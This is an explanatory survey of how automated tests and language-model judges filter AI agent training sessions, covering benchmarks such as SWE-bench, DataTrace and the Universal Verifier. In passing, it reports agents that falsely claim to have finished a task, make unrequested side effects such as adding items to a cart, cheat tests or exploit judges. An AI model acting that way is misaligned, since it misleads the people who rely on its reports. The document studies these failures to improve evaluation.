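# Automated Verifiers and Quality Judges for Filtering AI Agent Training Sessions

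## What is an agent session, and why is it filtered before training?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. Developers train many agents on records of earlier attempts at similar tasks. Some of those attempts fail, some succeed after many unnecessary steps, and some only appear to succeed. A training set can include tens of thousands of attempts, too many for people to read, so developers leave most of the sorting to automated evaluators. An evaluator can be a program that runs tests on the agent's work, or another language model that reads the record and grades it.

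The full record of one attempt at one task is a session. Research papers more often call it a trajectory or a rollout.

### What a session contains

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a coding agent's work with three terms. The state is the full condition of the agent's environment at a given moment, including the files, source code and running processes, and the agent never sees all of it. An action is what the model writes at one step, usually some reasoning followed by a command. An observation is what the environment returns, such as the command's output or an error message.

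The first observation is the task description. At step $t$, the agent's history $h_t$ contains that description followed by each earlier action and its result, in order. The agent chooses its next action based only on this history. The session is the complete history at the end of the attempt.

In an invented example, a user complains that a calendar library treats 2000 as an ordinary year, although it was a leap year. The agent receives the complaint and a copy of the code.

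| Step | Reasoning and action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for the leap-year rule by searching the code | `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` |
| 2 | Blames the exception for century years and deletes it | File updated |
| 3 | Runs the tests | One failure: 1900 was not a leap year |
| 4 | Restores the exception, but exempts years divisible by 400 | File updated |
| 5 | Runs the tests again | All tests pass |
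| 6 | Submits the change | Session ends |

The agent made a mistake at step 2 and fixed it at step 4 because a test happened to cover the year 1900. Someone who looked only at the submitted code would find nothing wrong.

### Training by imitation

The simplest way to use a session is to train a model to reproduce it. The model that produced the session is the teacher and the model in training is the student, though they can be the same model. Training goes through the session token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At each token it computes the probability that the student would have written that token, given everything before it, and then adjusts the student to make that probability higher. The quantity that training minimizes, the loss, is

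$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t,\, a_{t,<k})$$

Here $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the action at step $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under a student with parameters $\theta$, and $w_t$ is a weight, normally 1.

The loss is computed only on the agent's own tokens. The student reads the observations as part of $h_t$ but is never trained to predict them. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training agents, explains that a student trained to predict tool results learns to invent them. In the calendar example, it would get better at writing plausible test reports when it should be running the tests. Verma adds that the loss still falls smoothly when this happens, so the training curves don't reveal the problem.

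Developers also vary the weights in other ways. *AgentTune* (2026) gives tool calls a weight of 2, reasoning that a malformed call does more harm than a clumsy sentence. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, gives weight only to the final turn of a multi-turn session and keeps the earlier failed attempts as context.

The formula doesn't depend on whether an action was a good idea. With every weight at 1, training on the calendar session makes the student more likely to delete the century rule after reading that line of code. It also makes the student more likely to find the right repair after a failed test, which is useful. But the next codebase may have no test for the year 1900, so if the student deletes the rule there, no failed test will prompt the repair.

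Flaws of this kind are common in sessions that pass. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that 7.6% to 9.3% of the passing sessions from two strong teacher models had used all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally, and had satisfied the tests by accident. In the passing sessions, 6.8% to 8.6% of file-viewing actions went back to material the agent had already seen. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model label every step in 5,000 successful sessions, and it marked 4.1% of the steps as harmful. That is probably an undercount, since the same model caught only 28% of the steps that people had marked harmful in a small hand-labelled sample.

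A copied error can also lead to others. Once the student departs from what the teacher did, it encounters observations that the teacher's sessions never contained. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes how one early deviation can lead to further errors even when the training set is full of successful sessions.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

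If a student model copies every session it is trained on, the obvious precaution is to train it only on successful ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this by sampling many sessions, discarding those an evaluator rejects, and training the model to imitate the rest.

Golubev and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. They began with 21,336 coding tasks, each with its own test suite, from about 3,400 Python repositories. They cut these to 7,249 by removing, among others, tasks with unclear descriptions and tasks whose tests gave different results on repeated runs. The model, which was both teacher and student, then attempted each remaining task ten times with a worked example in its instructions.

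The researchers kept a session only if the agent's final change to the code passed the task's tests. Of roughly 72,000 attempts, they kept 6,548, or about 9%.

Many of the sessions that passed the filter still contained bad turns. The untrained model often broke the format that the surrounding software required, either by not marking its command as a command or by issuing several in one turn, and the software returned an error. Golubev and colleagues set the training weight of those turns to zero, so they stayed in the student's context but the student did not learn to produce them. They then trained for a single pass over the data.

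The model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 11.4% to 20.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that people had selected for clear wording and reliable tests. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the filter, because the figure reflects the combined effect of the selection, the masking and the practice in the right format. The researchers say the untrained model's main problem was poor instruction following, and that this stage mostly taught it to interact correctly with its environment.

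Papers usually trace the method of training only on successful sessions to 2023 work on mathematical reasoning. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, calling it "filtered behavior cloning". SWE-Gym, which first appeared in 2024, is a set of 2,438 tasks with runnable tests. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on only 491 successful sessions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%.

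Adding 868 successful sessions from the student itself lowered success on the smaller SWE-bench Lite from 15.3% to 8.7%. It is not clear why a model's own sessions hurt here but helped in the Qwen2.5-72B study. One plausible reason is that the 72B model still had to learn the command format, which is easy to learn, while the SWE-Gym student had already learned from stronger teachers.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created about 50,000 tasks by planting bugs in working code from 128 repositories. Their teacher models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, with a 36% success rate. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successful sessions per task, because easy tasks that the teachers solved repeatedly were overrepresented in the data and made the student model worse. That left 5,016 sessions, and a 32-billion-parameter student trained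 on them reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

Those scores are old, but the method is still in use. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) use it in *Marathoner* as the first training stage for an agent meant to work for ten hours or more. Their teacher is the model Kimi K3, and they keep only the sessions that pass every test. They note that a passing session also shows that the task was solvable, which matters when a program has generated the tasks.

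### Four uses for a score

Rejection sampling, still the most common arrangement, uses an evaluator to keep or drop whole sessions. According to *FailForge* (2026), most training pipelines for coding agents keep the verified sessions and discard the failures. The method also works outside programming. *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains an agent to run statistical tests, and keeps a teacher's session only if the record is well formed and its conclusion matches the known answer. It kept 3,851 of 4,611 sessions, about 84%, compared with 9% in the Qwen2.5-72B study. How much a filter removes depends heavily on the teacher and the difficulty of the tasks. Dropping failures can also remove examples of diagnosis and recovery, as Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Terminal Agents*.

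A score can also rank sessions. In one of their experiments Pan and colleagues had more successes than they wanted for the easier tasks, so they kept at most two per task and preferred those that took the fewest turns. (They also trained a model to pick the best of several attempts when the agent is in use, which is ranking without any training of the agent.)

Scoring single steps and changing $w_t$ in the loss gives finer control. Masking badly formatted turns is a simple case. Slinko and colleagues go further and mask the steps that a critic model labels harmful. In the calendar session, a weight of zero on step 2 would keep the mistake, the failed test and the repair in the text, but the student would not be trained to make the mistake.

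The remaining use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and has no example to copy. The model attempts a task several times, an evaluator scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely and those in the worse-scoring ones less likely. A common method compares each score with the average of its group:

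$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two out of ten attempts pass. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of 2 and each failing one gets −0.5. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training then changes the model slightly, and the updated model makes a new set of attempts.

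Golubev and colleagues continued training their 20.5% model in this way, using the test result as the reward and penalizing very long sessions, and reached 39.0%. A teacher's sessions cannot simply replace the model's own at this stage because, as Verma explains, the update compares the model's current probability for an action with its probability when it took that action. The comparison is meaningless if a different model took the action.

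Discarding a failed session therefore keeps the student from copying it in imitation learning, but in reinforcement learning it removes the penalty for the failure. Golubev and colleagues warn against dropping sessions that run past the length limit, because in their setting the agent was stuck in a loop in many of these sessions, and looping could become more frequent without the penalty.

### Verifiers and judges, outcomes and process

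A verifier applies an objective check, such as running a test suite or comparing a final answer with a known one. A judge is a language model that reads the session, and sometimes investigates it, before returning a verdict or grade. It often uses a rubric, a list of criteria with points or weights. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses both to train a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and for part of the data, executable code also marks the prediction right or wrong. The judge's grades and the code's results are weighted nine to one, and the objective code check makes the judge harder to exploit.

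Researchers use the word "verifier" loosely. Pan and colleagues use it for a model they trained to estimate an agent's chance of success, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses it for language models that grade against rubrics. The 2026 paper also describes a general move from deterministic checks towards such models in fields that have no ground truth to check against.

Both tests and judges can score either outcome or process. An outcome score measures whether the agent accomplished the task, and a process score measures how well it worked, whatever the result. Tests usually supply outcome scores and judges often supply process scores, but a test can also check the process objectively by detecting a malformed command, and a judge can decide whether a written report answers the question. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two scores for reasoning models: outcome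 scores are reliable if the verifier is, but they don't show which steps helped. Process scores do, but they usually come from a trained model, which can be biased and which the student can learn to exploit.

### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

Any evaluator makes two kinds of error, which do different damage. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sessions are truly good, and an evaluator sorts them as follows.

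| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sessions | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Bad sessions | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of bad sessions that the evaluator accepts (80 of 800, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of good sessions that it rejects (20 of 200, also 10%). Precision is the share of accepted sessions that are good (180 of 260, or 69%). Precision matters most directly for imitation training, because the student is trained only on the accepted sessions, and nearly a third of them are bad in this example.

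Precision depends on the teacher as well as the evaluator. If both error rates stay at 10% but 800 of the 1,000 sessions are good, precision rises to 97%. If only 90 are good, which is close to the pass rate in the Qwen2.5-72B study, the evaluator accepts 81 good sessions and 91 bad ones, so more than half of the training set is bad.

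## How do objective checks decide whether a session succeeded?

Most objective checks test only the result of a session, such as a code change, the contents of a database, an answer or a plan, and not how the agent produced it. A program compares the result with a standard and returns pass or fail. Choosing the standard requires judgement, and most errors come from that choice rather than from the comparison.

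### Unit tests on a code patch

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and fails if the outcome is wrong. Many coding tasks for agents come from the history of open-source projects, where a user reported a problem and a developer fixed it. The developer's fix is called the reference patch, and the agent's patch must pass the tests that came with that fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, the larger benchmark behind SWE-bench Verified. Some tests fail on the original code and must start passing. Others already pass and must keep passing, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. Checking a session takes four steps:

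1. Restore the code to its state before the developer's fix, in a container (an isolated environment with the right software versions).
2. Apply the agent's patch.
3. Run all the tests, which the agent has not seen.
4. Accept the session only if every test passes.

In the calendar example, a test that 2000 is a leap year would have to start passing, and a test that 1900 is not a leap year would have to keep passing. A patch that only deletes the century rule would fail the second test, so the check would reject it.

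Building the containers takes the most work. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories for SWE-Gym, but built working environments for only 11 of the repositories. That took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor hours, and left 2,438 usable tasks. They kept a task only if the reference patch passed more tests than the original code, which confirms that the tests respond to the fix. On average, a task has about 760 tests, 10 of which must change from failing to passing.

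### Final states and reference answers

If the agent's job is to change a database or a set of files, a checker can start every session from the same saved state and compare the final state with the correct one. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) did this in *DataTrace* for data pipelines, the processing steps that turn raw records into figures such as daily revenue. They planted a fault in a working pipeline and asked an agent to find it and, optionally, repair it. To check a repair, their program compared row counts and sums in the pipeline's output with those from before the fault.

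An agent can pass this check without understanding the fault. Kwok and colleagues wrote crude patches that involve no diagnosis, such as filling in missing values or deleting duplicate rows. At least one of these patches restored the expected output in 51% of the 53 tasks where the check could detect the fault. In 11 other tasks, the fault changed neither the counts nor the sums, so the check could not detect it. On a separate set of 43 tasks, most of them built from real business pipelines, an agent that did nothing passed 56% of the time, mainly because the planted fault did not carry through to those pipelines' output.

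When a question has a known answer, the check can compare the agent's answer with it, as Fisher-R1 does with the conclusions of statistical tests. DataTrace likewise checks whether the object an agent blames is the one with the planted fault. Exact matching gives no credit for a partly correct answer. When the planted fault was missing values, agents named the right kind of fault 93% of the time but blamed the right object only 6% of the time.

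Matching works badly for code, because many different patches can fix the same bug. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct patch for the plotting library Matplotlib that scored only 0.47 out of 1 for textual similarity to the reference patch. The agent had written a condition inline where the developer had used a helper variable.

### Validators for plans

Some agents have to produce a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A program can check a plan exactly if someone has described the situation in a formal language such as PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL description lists the facts that can be true and gives each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what becomes true or false afterwards).

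The validator starts with the initial facts and goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions do not hold, it rejects the plan. Otherwise, it updates the facts according to the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. For example, if a robot must open a door before walking through it, a plan that puts the walk first fails at that action.

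A valid plan can still fail in reality if the description is wrong. For example, if the description doesn't say that a door must be open before the robot can walk through it, the validator would accept a plan in which the robot walks into a closed door.

*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that write such descriptions themselves. It notes that standard validators catch badly formed descriptions but miss errors of behaviour, such as a goal that no sequence of actions can reach. In its results, validation barely distinguished two systems that both used the model GPT-4.1-mini. Their descriptions passed parsing and validation 78% and 79% of the time, but scored 60 and 70 out of 100 on how well the predicates, preconditions and effects matched a reference description.

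### Cheap gates

Running a test suite or rebuilding a pipeline takes time, so it makes sense to discard unusable sessions first. A gate is a pass-or-fail condition that a session must meet before any graded score counts. The fastest gates need only the text of the record. For example, a format gate rejects sessions with actions that the surrounding software cannot read, and a length gate rejects sessions that are suspiciously short or too long to train on.

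Zeng and colleagues clean their evaluator's training data by removing malformed or interrupted exchanges and records of fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns. Pan and colleagues remove sessions of more than 32,000 tokens from their own evaluator's training data.

Two other signs of failure are easy to compute. Pan and colleagues count an agent as stuck if it repeats the same action three times in a row, and also record whether it changed any code. Before training, their 32-billion-parameter model got stuck in 29% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified and changed no code in 9.5%.

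Tool errors are a weaker sign of failure, because a gate that rejects every session with an error would also remove those in which the agent recovered. Length has a similar problem, since some sessions are long because the task was hard.

### Tests that a model wrote

Many tasks come without tests or a reference answer. One solution is to have a model write the tests, as Hu and colleagues do in Agent2World. Their agents turn plain-language descriptions into small simulated worlds, written either in PDDL or as ordinary programs. No human has written tests for these worlds, so two other agents test them.

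One tester reads the description and writes unit tests for the actions and rules it mentions. The other tries out actions and tasks in the simulated world, looking for problems such as goals it cannot reach. They produce a report, the developer agent revises its program, and testing repeats for two or three rounds, depending on the benchmark. A session enters the training set only if the final program runs, passes the generated tests and satisfies the play-testing checks where those apply. Hu and colleagues collected 1,526 sessions this way with GPT-4.1-mini. The sessions include the failed versions and the repairs.

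After training on these sessions, the small model Llama-3.1-8B produced PDDL descriptions that parsed and validated 45% of the time, up from 28%. The average relative improvement across all three benchmarks was 31%. The baseline is the same model before training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the tests from that of practice on similar tasks.

The same model plays both the developer and the testers. If it misreads the description, it may write a faulty program and then a test that the faulty program passes. This risk is greatest when a model writes tests by reading the code they are meant to check. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls this a "circularity of error", because the tests then match what the code does, whether or not it is correct. For example, a model that wrote tests from the faulty calendar library could treat "not a leap year" as the correct answer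 for 2000. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also names tests that agree with faulty code as a central unsolved problem.

Generated tests can be wrong in simpler ways too. *Consistency Meets Verification* cites earlier work in which the share of model-written unit tests that were invalid was often between 34% and 62%. To address this, the paper compares the generated tests with several candidate solutions and looks for agreement. That catches isolated mistakes, but probably not a misunderstanding that the tests and solutions share.

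A reference patch makes it easier to check a test, because a useful test should fail on the original code and pass on the patched code. Even then, the test may not match the task description. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes a very large collection of coding tasks with model-written test scripts, reports that some tests had this problem and could cause both false positives and false negatives. It used another agent to judge the quality of each task, including its tests, but that agent agreed with human labels only 78.7% of the time.

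### Models that stand in for tests

Private and older codebases often have no usable tests, and it may be impossible to rebuild the environment needed to run them. A developer can instead train a model to predict whether a patch would pass tests. This model is a judge, though its builders usually call it a verifier.

Pan and colleagues' verifier for SWE-Gym is an early example. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to read a whole session, including the task description and the agent's code changes, and to answer yes or no. The training data consisted of 1,318 successful sessions and as many failed ones, with labels from the real tests. To get a score between 0 and 1, they compare the probabilities of the two answers:

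$$r = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

They then had their agent attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified up to 16 times and submitted the attempt with the highest score. This solved 32.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for a single attempt. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the tasks, so choosing by score achieved about half of the possible improvement. The results also depended on which sessions the verifier was trained on. With eight attempts per task, a verifier trained only on sessions from GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, while one trained on a mixture that included the agent's own sessions reached 27%.

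Pan and colleagues' model reads only the session record, so it cannot look up a file that the agent never opened. Zeng and colleagues' system, Dockerless, can look up such files. It receives the task description, the reference patch and the agent's patch, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and whether other code could break. For each question, a separate agent searches the codebase with read-only commands and returns a short answer with evidence. Dockerless then reads the answers and gives a verdict of 0 or 1, which the same formula converts to a score. In the Matplotlib example, the correct patch scored 0.996.

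To train Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5, work through the whole procedure on patches with known test results. They then fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on only the examples whose final verdict matched the tests. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning applied to the evaluator. As usual with this method, some of the examples kept may reach the correct verdict through poor reasoning.

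Each verifier's accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct patch higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on 500 samples from SWE-bench Verified and 72.1% on 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash. The best general-purpose models without special training reached 75.9% and 63.9% on the two benchmarks, and Pan and colleagues' older verifier reached 61.0% and 53.7%.

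The searches through the codebase contributed little of that lead, since Dockerless still scored 78.3% on the SWE-bench Verified samples without any questions. The rest probably comes from its training and from access to the reference patch, which Pan and colleagues' model does not have.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the effect on agents. They collected 16,000 sessions in a bare environment where the projects' own tests could not run, and trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on different selections of those sessions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks.

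| Training sessions | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| 4,000 at random | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| 4,000 from full environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |

Training on the best 4,000 sessions beat training on a random 4,000 on every benchmark, while training on all 16,000 did nothing useful. The selected sessions produced a large gain over the untrained model only on the Multilingual benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was five tasks out of 500. The last row shows that a developer can do about as well without containers, but it doesn't compare filters alone, because those agents also worked in better environments.

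An agent trained by reinforcement learning with Dockerless as the reward solved 62.0%, 50.0% and 35.2% of the tasks. An agent trained with real tests as the reward and full environments solved 62.4%, 51.3% and 35.7%. Scoring took only 7% of the time per session.

Dockerless still depends on human work, because someone must already have solved the task to produce the reference patch. It also learned from test results, and Zeng and colleagues measured its accuracy against test results. Any systematic error in the tests therefore carries over to the model without showing up in the AUC.

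### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for such errors, choosing tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, a patch could pass only if it shared particular implementation details with the reference patch. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention.

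One task concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The user wants the diagrams to include type information. The developer's solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three problems that a developer fixed in a single change, but the task description covers only one of them.

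The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for a strong model, and flawed tests are probably more common among those. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more flawed tests among the unaudited tasks. That is still a lot, given that three experts had already reviewed every task.

Overly strict tests can also distort a training set. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a specific new parameter in the web framework Django, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. A filter based on such a test would discard correct solutions from agents that worked from the task description and keep solutions from agents that had memorized the original fix.

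OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Rule-based checks on web agents also reject some valid sessions. But for 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common complaint from engineers in the second audit was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

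### Tests that accept poor work

A stricter standard for a patch is whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI agent patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing if a person or a model had written it.

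Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of them. If 68% counts as a perfect score, the agents' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than their test score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

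If a good session is one that ends in a mergeable patch, the tests have a precision of only about 50%. Some of the rejected patches had problems with style or the project's conventions, while others had more serious faults, such as breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem. Even the stylistic faults matter for imitation training.

The researchers do not interpret the comparison as showing a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would have received comments and revised the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the stylistic faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

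The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. This suggests far fewer wrongful rejections than OpenAI's audit does. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and 27 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. On ordinary tasks, tests may well accept poor patches more often than they reject valid ones, even without counting agents that cheat the tests.

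### Right answers without evidence

A check on the result can also be correct and still accept a session that teaches the wrong lesson. In one DataTrace task, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million, and no error appears. The cause is a table several steps earlier that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. One agent inspects the exchange rates and payments, follows the calculation through to the dashboard, and identifies the right table. Another reads only the dashboard and a log and guesses the same table, so a check on the answer accepts both sessions.

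Kwok and colleagues planted the fault, so they know which objects connect it to the symptom. They call a correct answer ungrounded if the agent inspected fewer than half of those objects. In a pilot with 180 sessions by three GPT models, 27% to 33% of the correct sessions were ungrounded, depending on the model, but these percentages come from only about 90 correct sessions. In the main evaluation, which covered seven newer models with 128 sessions each, the range was 15% to 23% and the average was 18%.

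The shortcuts occurred in tasks where something had visibly failed, which accounted for all 75 ungrounded answers in the main evaluation. The 105 correct answers to tasks where a figure was silently wrong were all grounded. In the pilot, renaming a column produced an error message that contained the column's name. GPT-5 identified the cause every time, but in 92% of those sessions it had not inspected enough of the evidence.

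The measure can be too strict as well, because it accepts only one route to each answer. In 7 of the 64 tasks in the main evaluation, an agent could follow a shortest path from symptom to cause and still fall below the threshold. An agent may also inspect an object without using it in its reasoning.

Adding an evidence check to the filter would remove the ungrounded sessions, but a student model that imitates the remaining sessions may still not learn to inspect the evidence. Kwok and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on demonstrations that all inspected the evidence properly. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 34%, but the ungrounded share of its correct answers also rose, from 10% to 39%. They suggest that short demonstrations taught the model to answer decisively more than to investigate. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning with a reward for inspecting the evidence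 worked better, reducing the ungrounded share from 16% to 5% and raising accuracy from 29% to 37%.

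## How does a model judge reach a verdict on a session?

If a user asks an agent to find a recommended product and order it from a shop, the correct final state depends on what the websites showed that day, so a developer cannot write it down in advance. Developers usually give such sessions to a model judge. Judges differ mainly in how much of the session they receive and whether they can gather more evidence.

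### One prompt, one verdict

The simplest judge is a single call to a language model. The prompt contains the task, the session record and a request for a verdict, and the model answers "success" or "failure". This method works for almost any task and costs little, but it has two weaknesses.

Long sessions are harder to judge. A web session can contain dozens of screenshots, and the decisive evidence may be a price or an error message in one of them. A judge that reads them all in one prompt can easily miss that evidence, and if the developer includes only the last few screenshots, it may be left out entirely.

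The other weakness is that the record includes the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that had to record one video but recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. A judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot accepted the session.

The WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge, two well-known judges of web agents, deal with these weaknesses differently. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares the input each one receives.

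| | WebVoyager evaluator | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | All, or by default the last 30 if there are too many | Only the most relevant |
| List of the agent's actions | No | Yes, in full |
| Agent's final answer | Yes | No |

The WebVoyager evaluator judges a session with a single prompt, while WebJudge works in three stages. It extracts the key points of the task, scores each screenshot for relevance, and reaches a verdict from the selected screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because the agent may have made it up.

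Not reading the agent's final answer protects the judge from false reports, but it also hides some failures. One agent in Rosset and colleagues' data had to list neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. It found the right page and collected the names of the maps, but never gave the list to the user. A judge that doesn't read the answer has little chance of noticing this.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

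Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Browserbase built a judge that reads all three kinds of evidence. They call it the Universal Verifier, although it runs no objective check. In one of their example sessions, the agent had to look up which men's face wash GQ or Men's Health rated best and then order it from Amazon.

The first step is to write a rubric. The model that writes it sees only the task, because an earlier version that wrote and scored the rubric in one call tended to invent criteria that the agent had already met. For the face wash, the rubric has three criteria:

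1. Identify the best face wash according to either magazine.
2. Find that product on Amazon.
3. Go through the purchase up to the critical point, but not beyond it.

The critical point is the last step before a transaction becomes binding. An agent without permission to continue should stop there. Rubrics written by a model have typical faults, such as criteria the user never asked for, and much of the work on the Universal Verifier went into preventing these faults.

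A model then scores the rubric for the first time, using only the text of the agent's actions. This text-only score is useful later because a model that sees the screenshots may supply evidence for a claim the agent made without any.

Next, the system scores every screenshot against every criterion for relevance. It makes one call per screenshot and runs the calls in parallel, and a small model is good enough for this step. These are some of the scores for the face wash session:

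| Screenshot | Identify the product | Find it on Amazon | Go through the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

For each criterion, the system keeps only the few highest-scoring screenshots. It breaks ties in favor of the later screenshot, which probably shows the more current state. If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the system can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. The main difference from WebJudge is that WebJudge picks one set of screenshots for the whole task. When a criterion depends on a single early screenshot, selecting per criterion prevents screenshots for other criteria from taking its place.

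A model then examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the criterion. The system uses this evidence to decide whether conditional criteria apply, such as those that depend on a product being out of stock, and to check whether the rubric's assumptions about the websites were right.

The second scoring pass uses the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. In the face wash session, the agent lost a point for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". In another session, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen showed 2.8%.

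The scoring instructions penalize claims that a screenshot contradicts, claims with no evidence, and claims that rest on an incomplete search, such as naming the best ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. But an agent may report that a business has no online booking if none of the pages it visited shows any, and it need not state something that the screenshots plainly confirm.

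A separate pass checks for side effects the user didn't request. The rubric cannot cover these, because nobody can list every way a task might go wrong before the agent attempts it. In one session, the user wanted to compare delivery times for an engine sensor at two shops, and the agent also added the sensor to the cart.

Finally, the system gives two scores. The process score is the share of the rubric's points that the agent earned. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Such a user would accept $6 for a price of $5.95, but not an unwanted warranty. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything else correctly, the process score can be perfect even though the outcome is a failure. The system also assigns each failure to one of 24 types and identifies the step where it happened.

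A typical session with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls: three to write the rubric and score it the first time, 47 for relevance, ten to extract evidence, and five for the remaining steps. Rosset and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts agree with human annotators about as often as the annotators agree with one another. They attribute this more to the judge's structure than to the underlying model, since the two older judges improved only modestly when given the same model.

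A good deal of human judgement went into the system, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts that one researcher refined over three weeks. Some of the largest improvements came from general rules the researcher worked out by reading sessions, such as separating minor quibbles from critical failures.

### Combining several runs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same session, because it samples its output at random. The Universal Verifier can therefore run its last three scoring steps (the scoring with screenshots, the search for side effects and the outcome verdict) several times in parallel. It takes the median of the process scores and the majority vote on the outcome.

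Taking the median score from several runs of the judge keeps one stray run from distorting the result. If three runs give a session scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the average is 0.68 but the median is 0.85. A majority vote does the same for yes-or-no verdicts. If each run were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote of three runs would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

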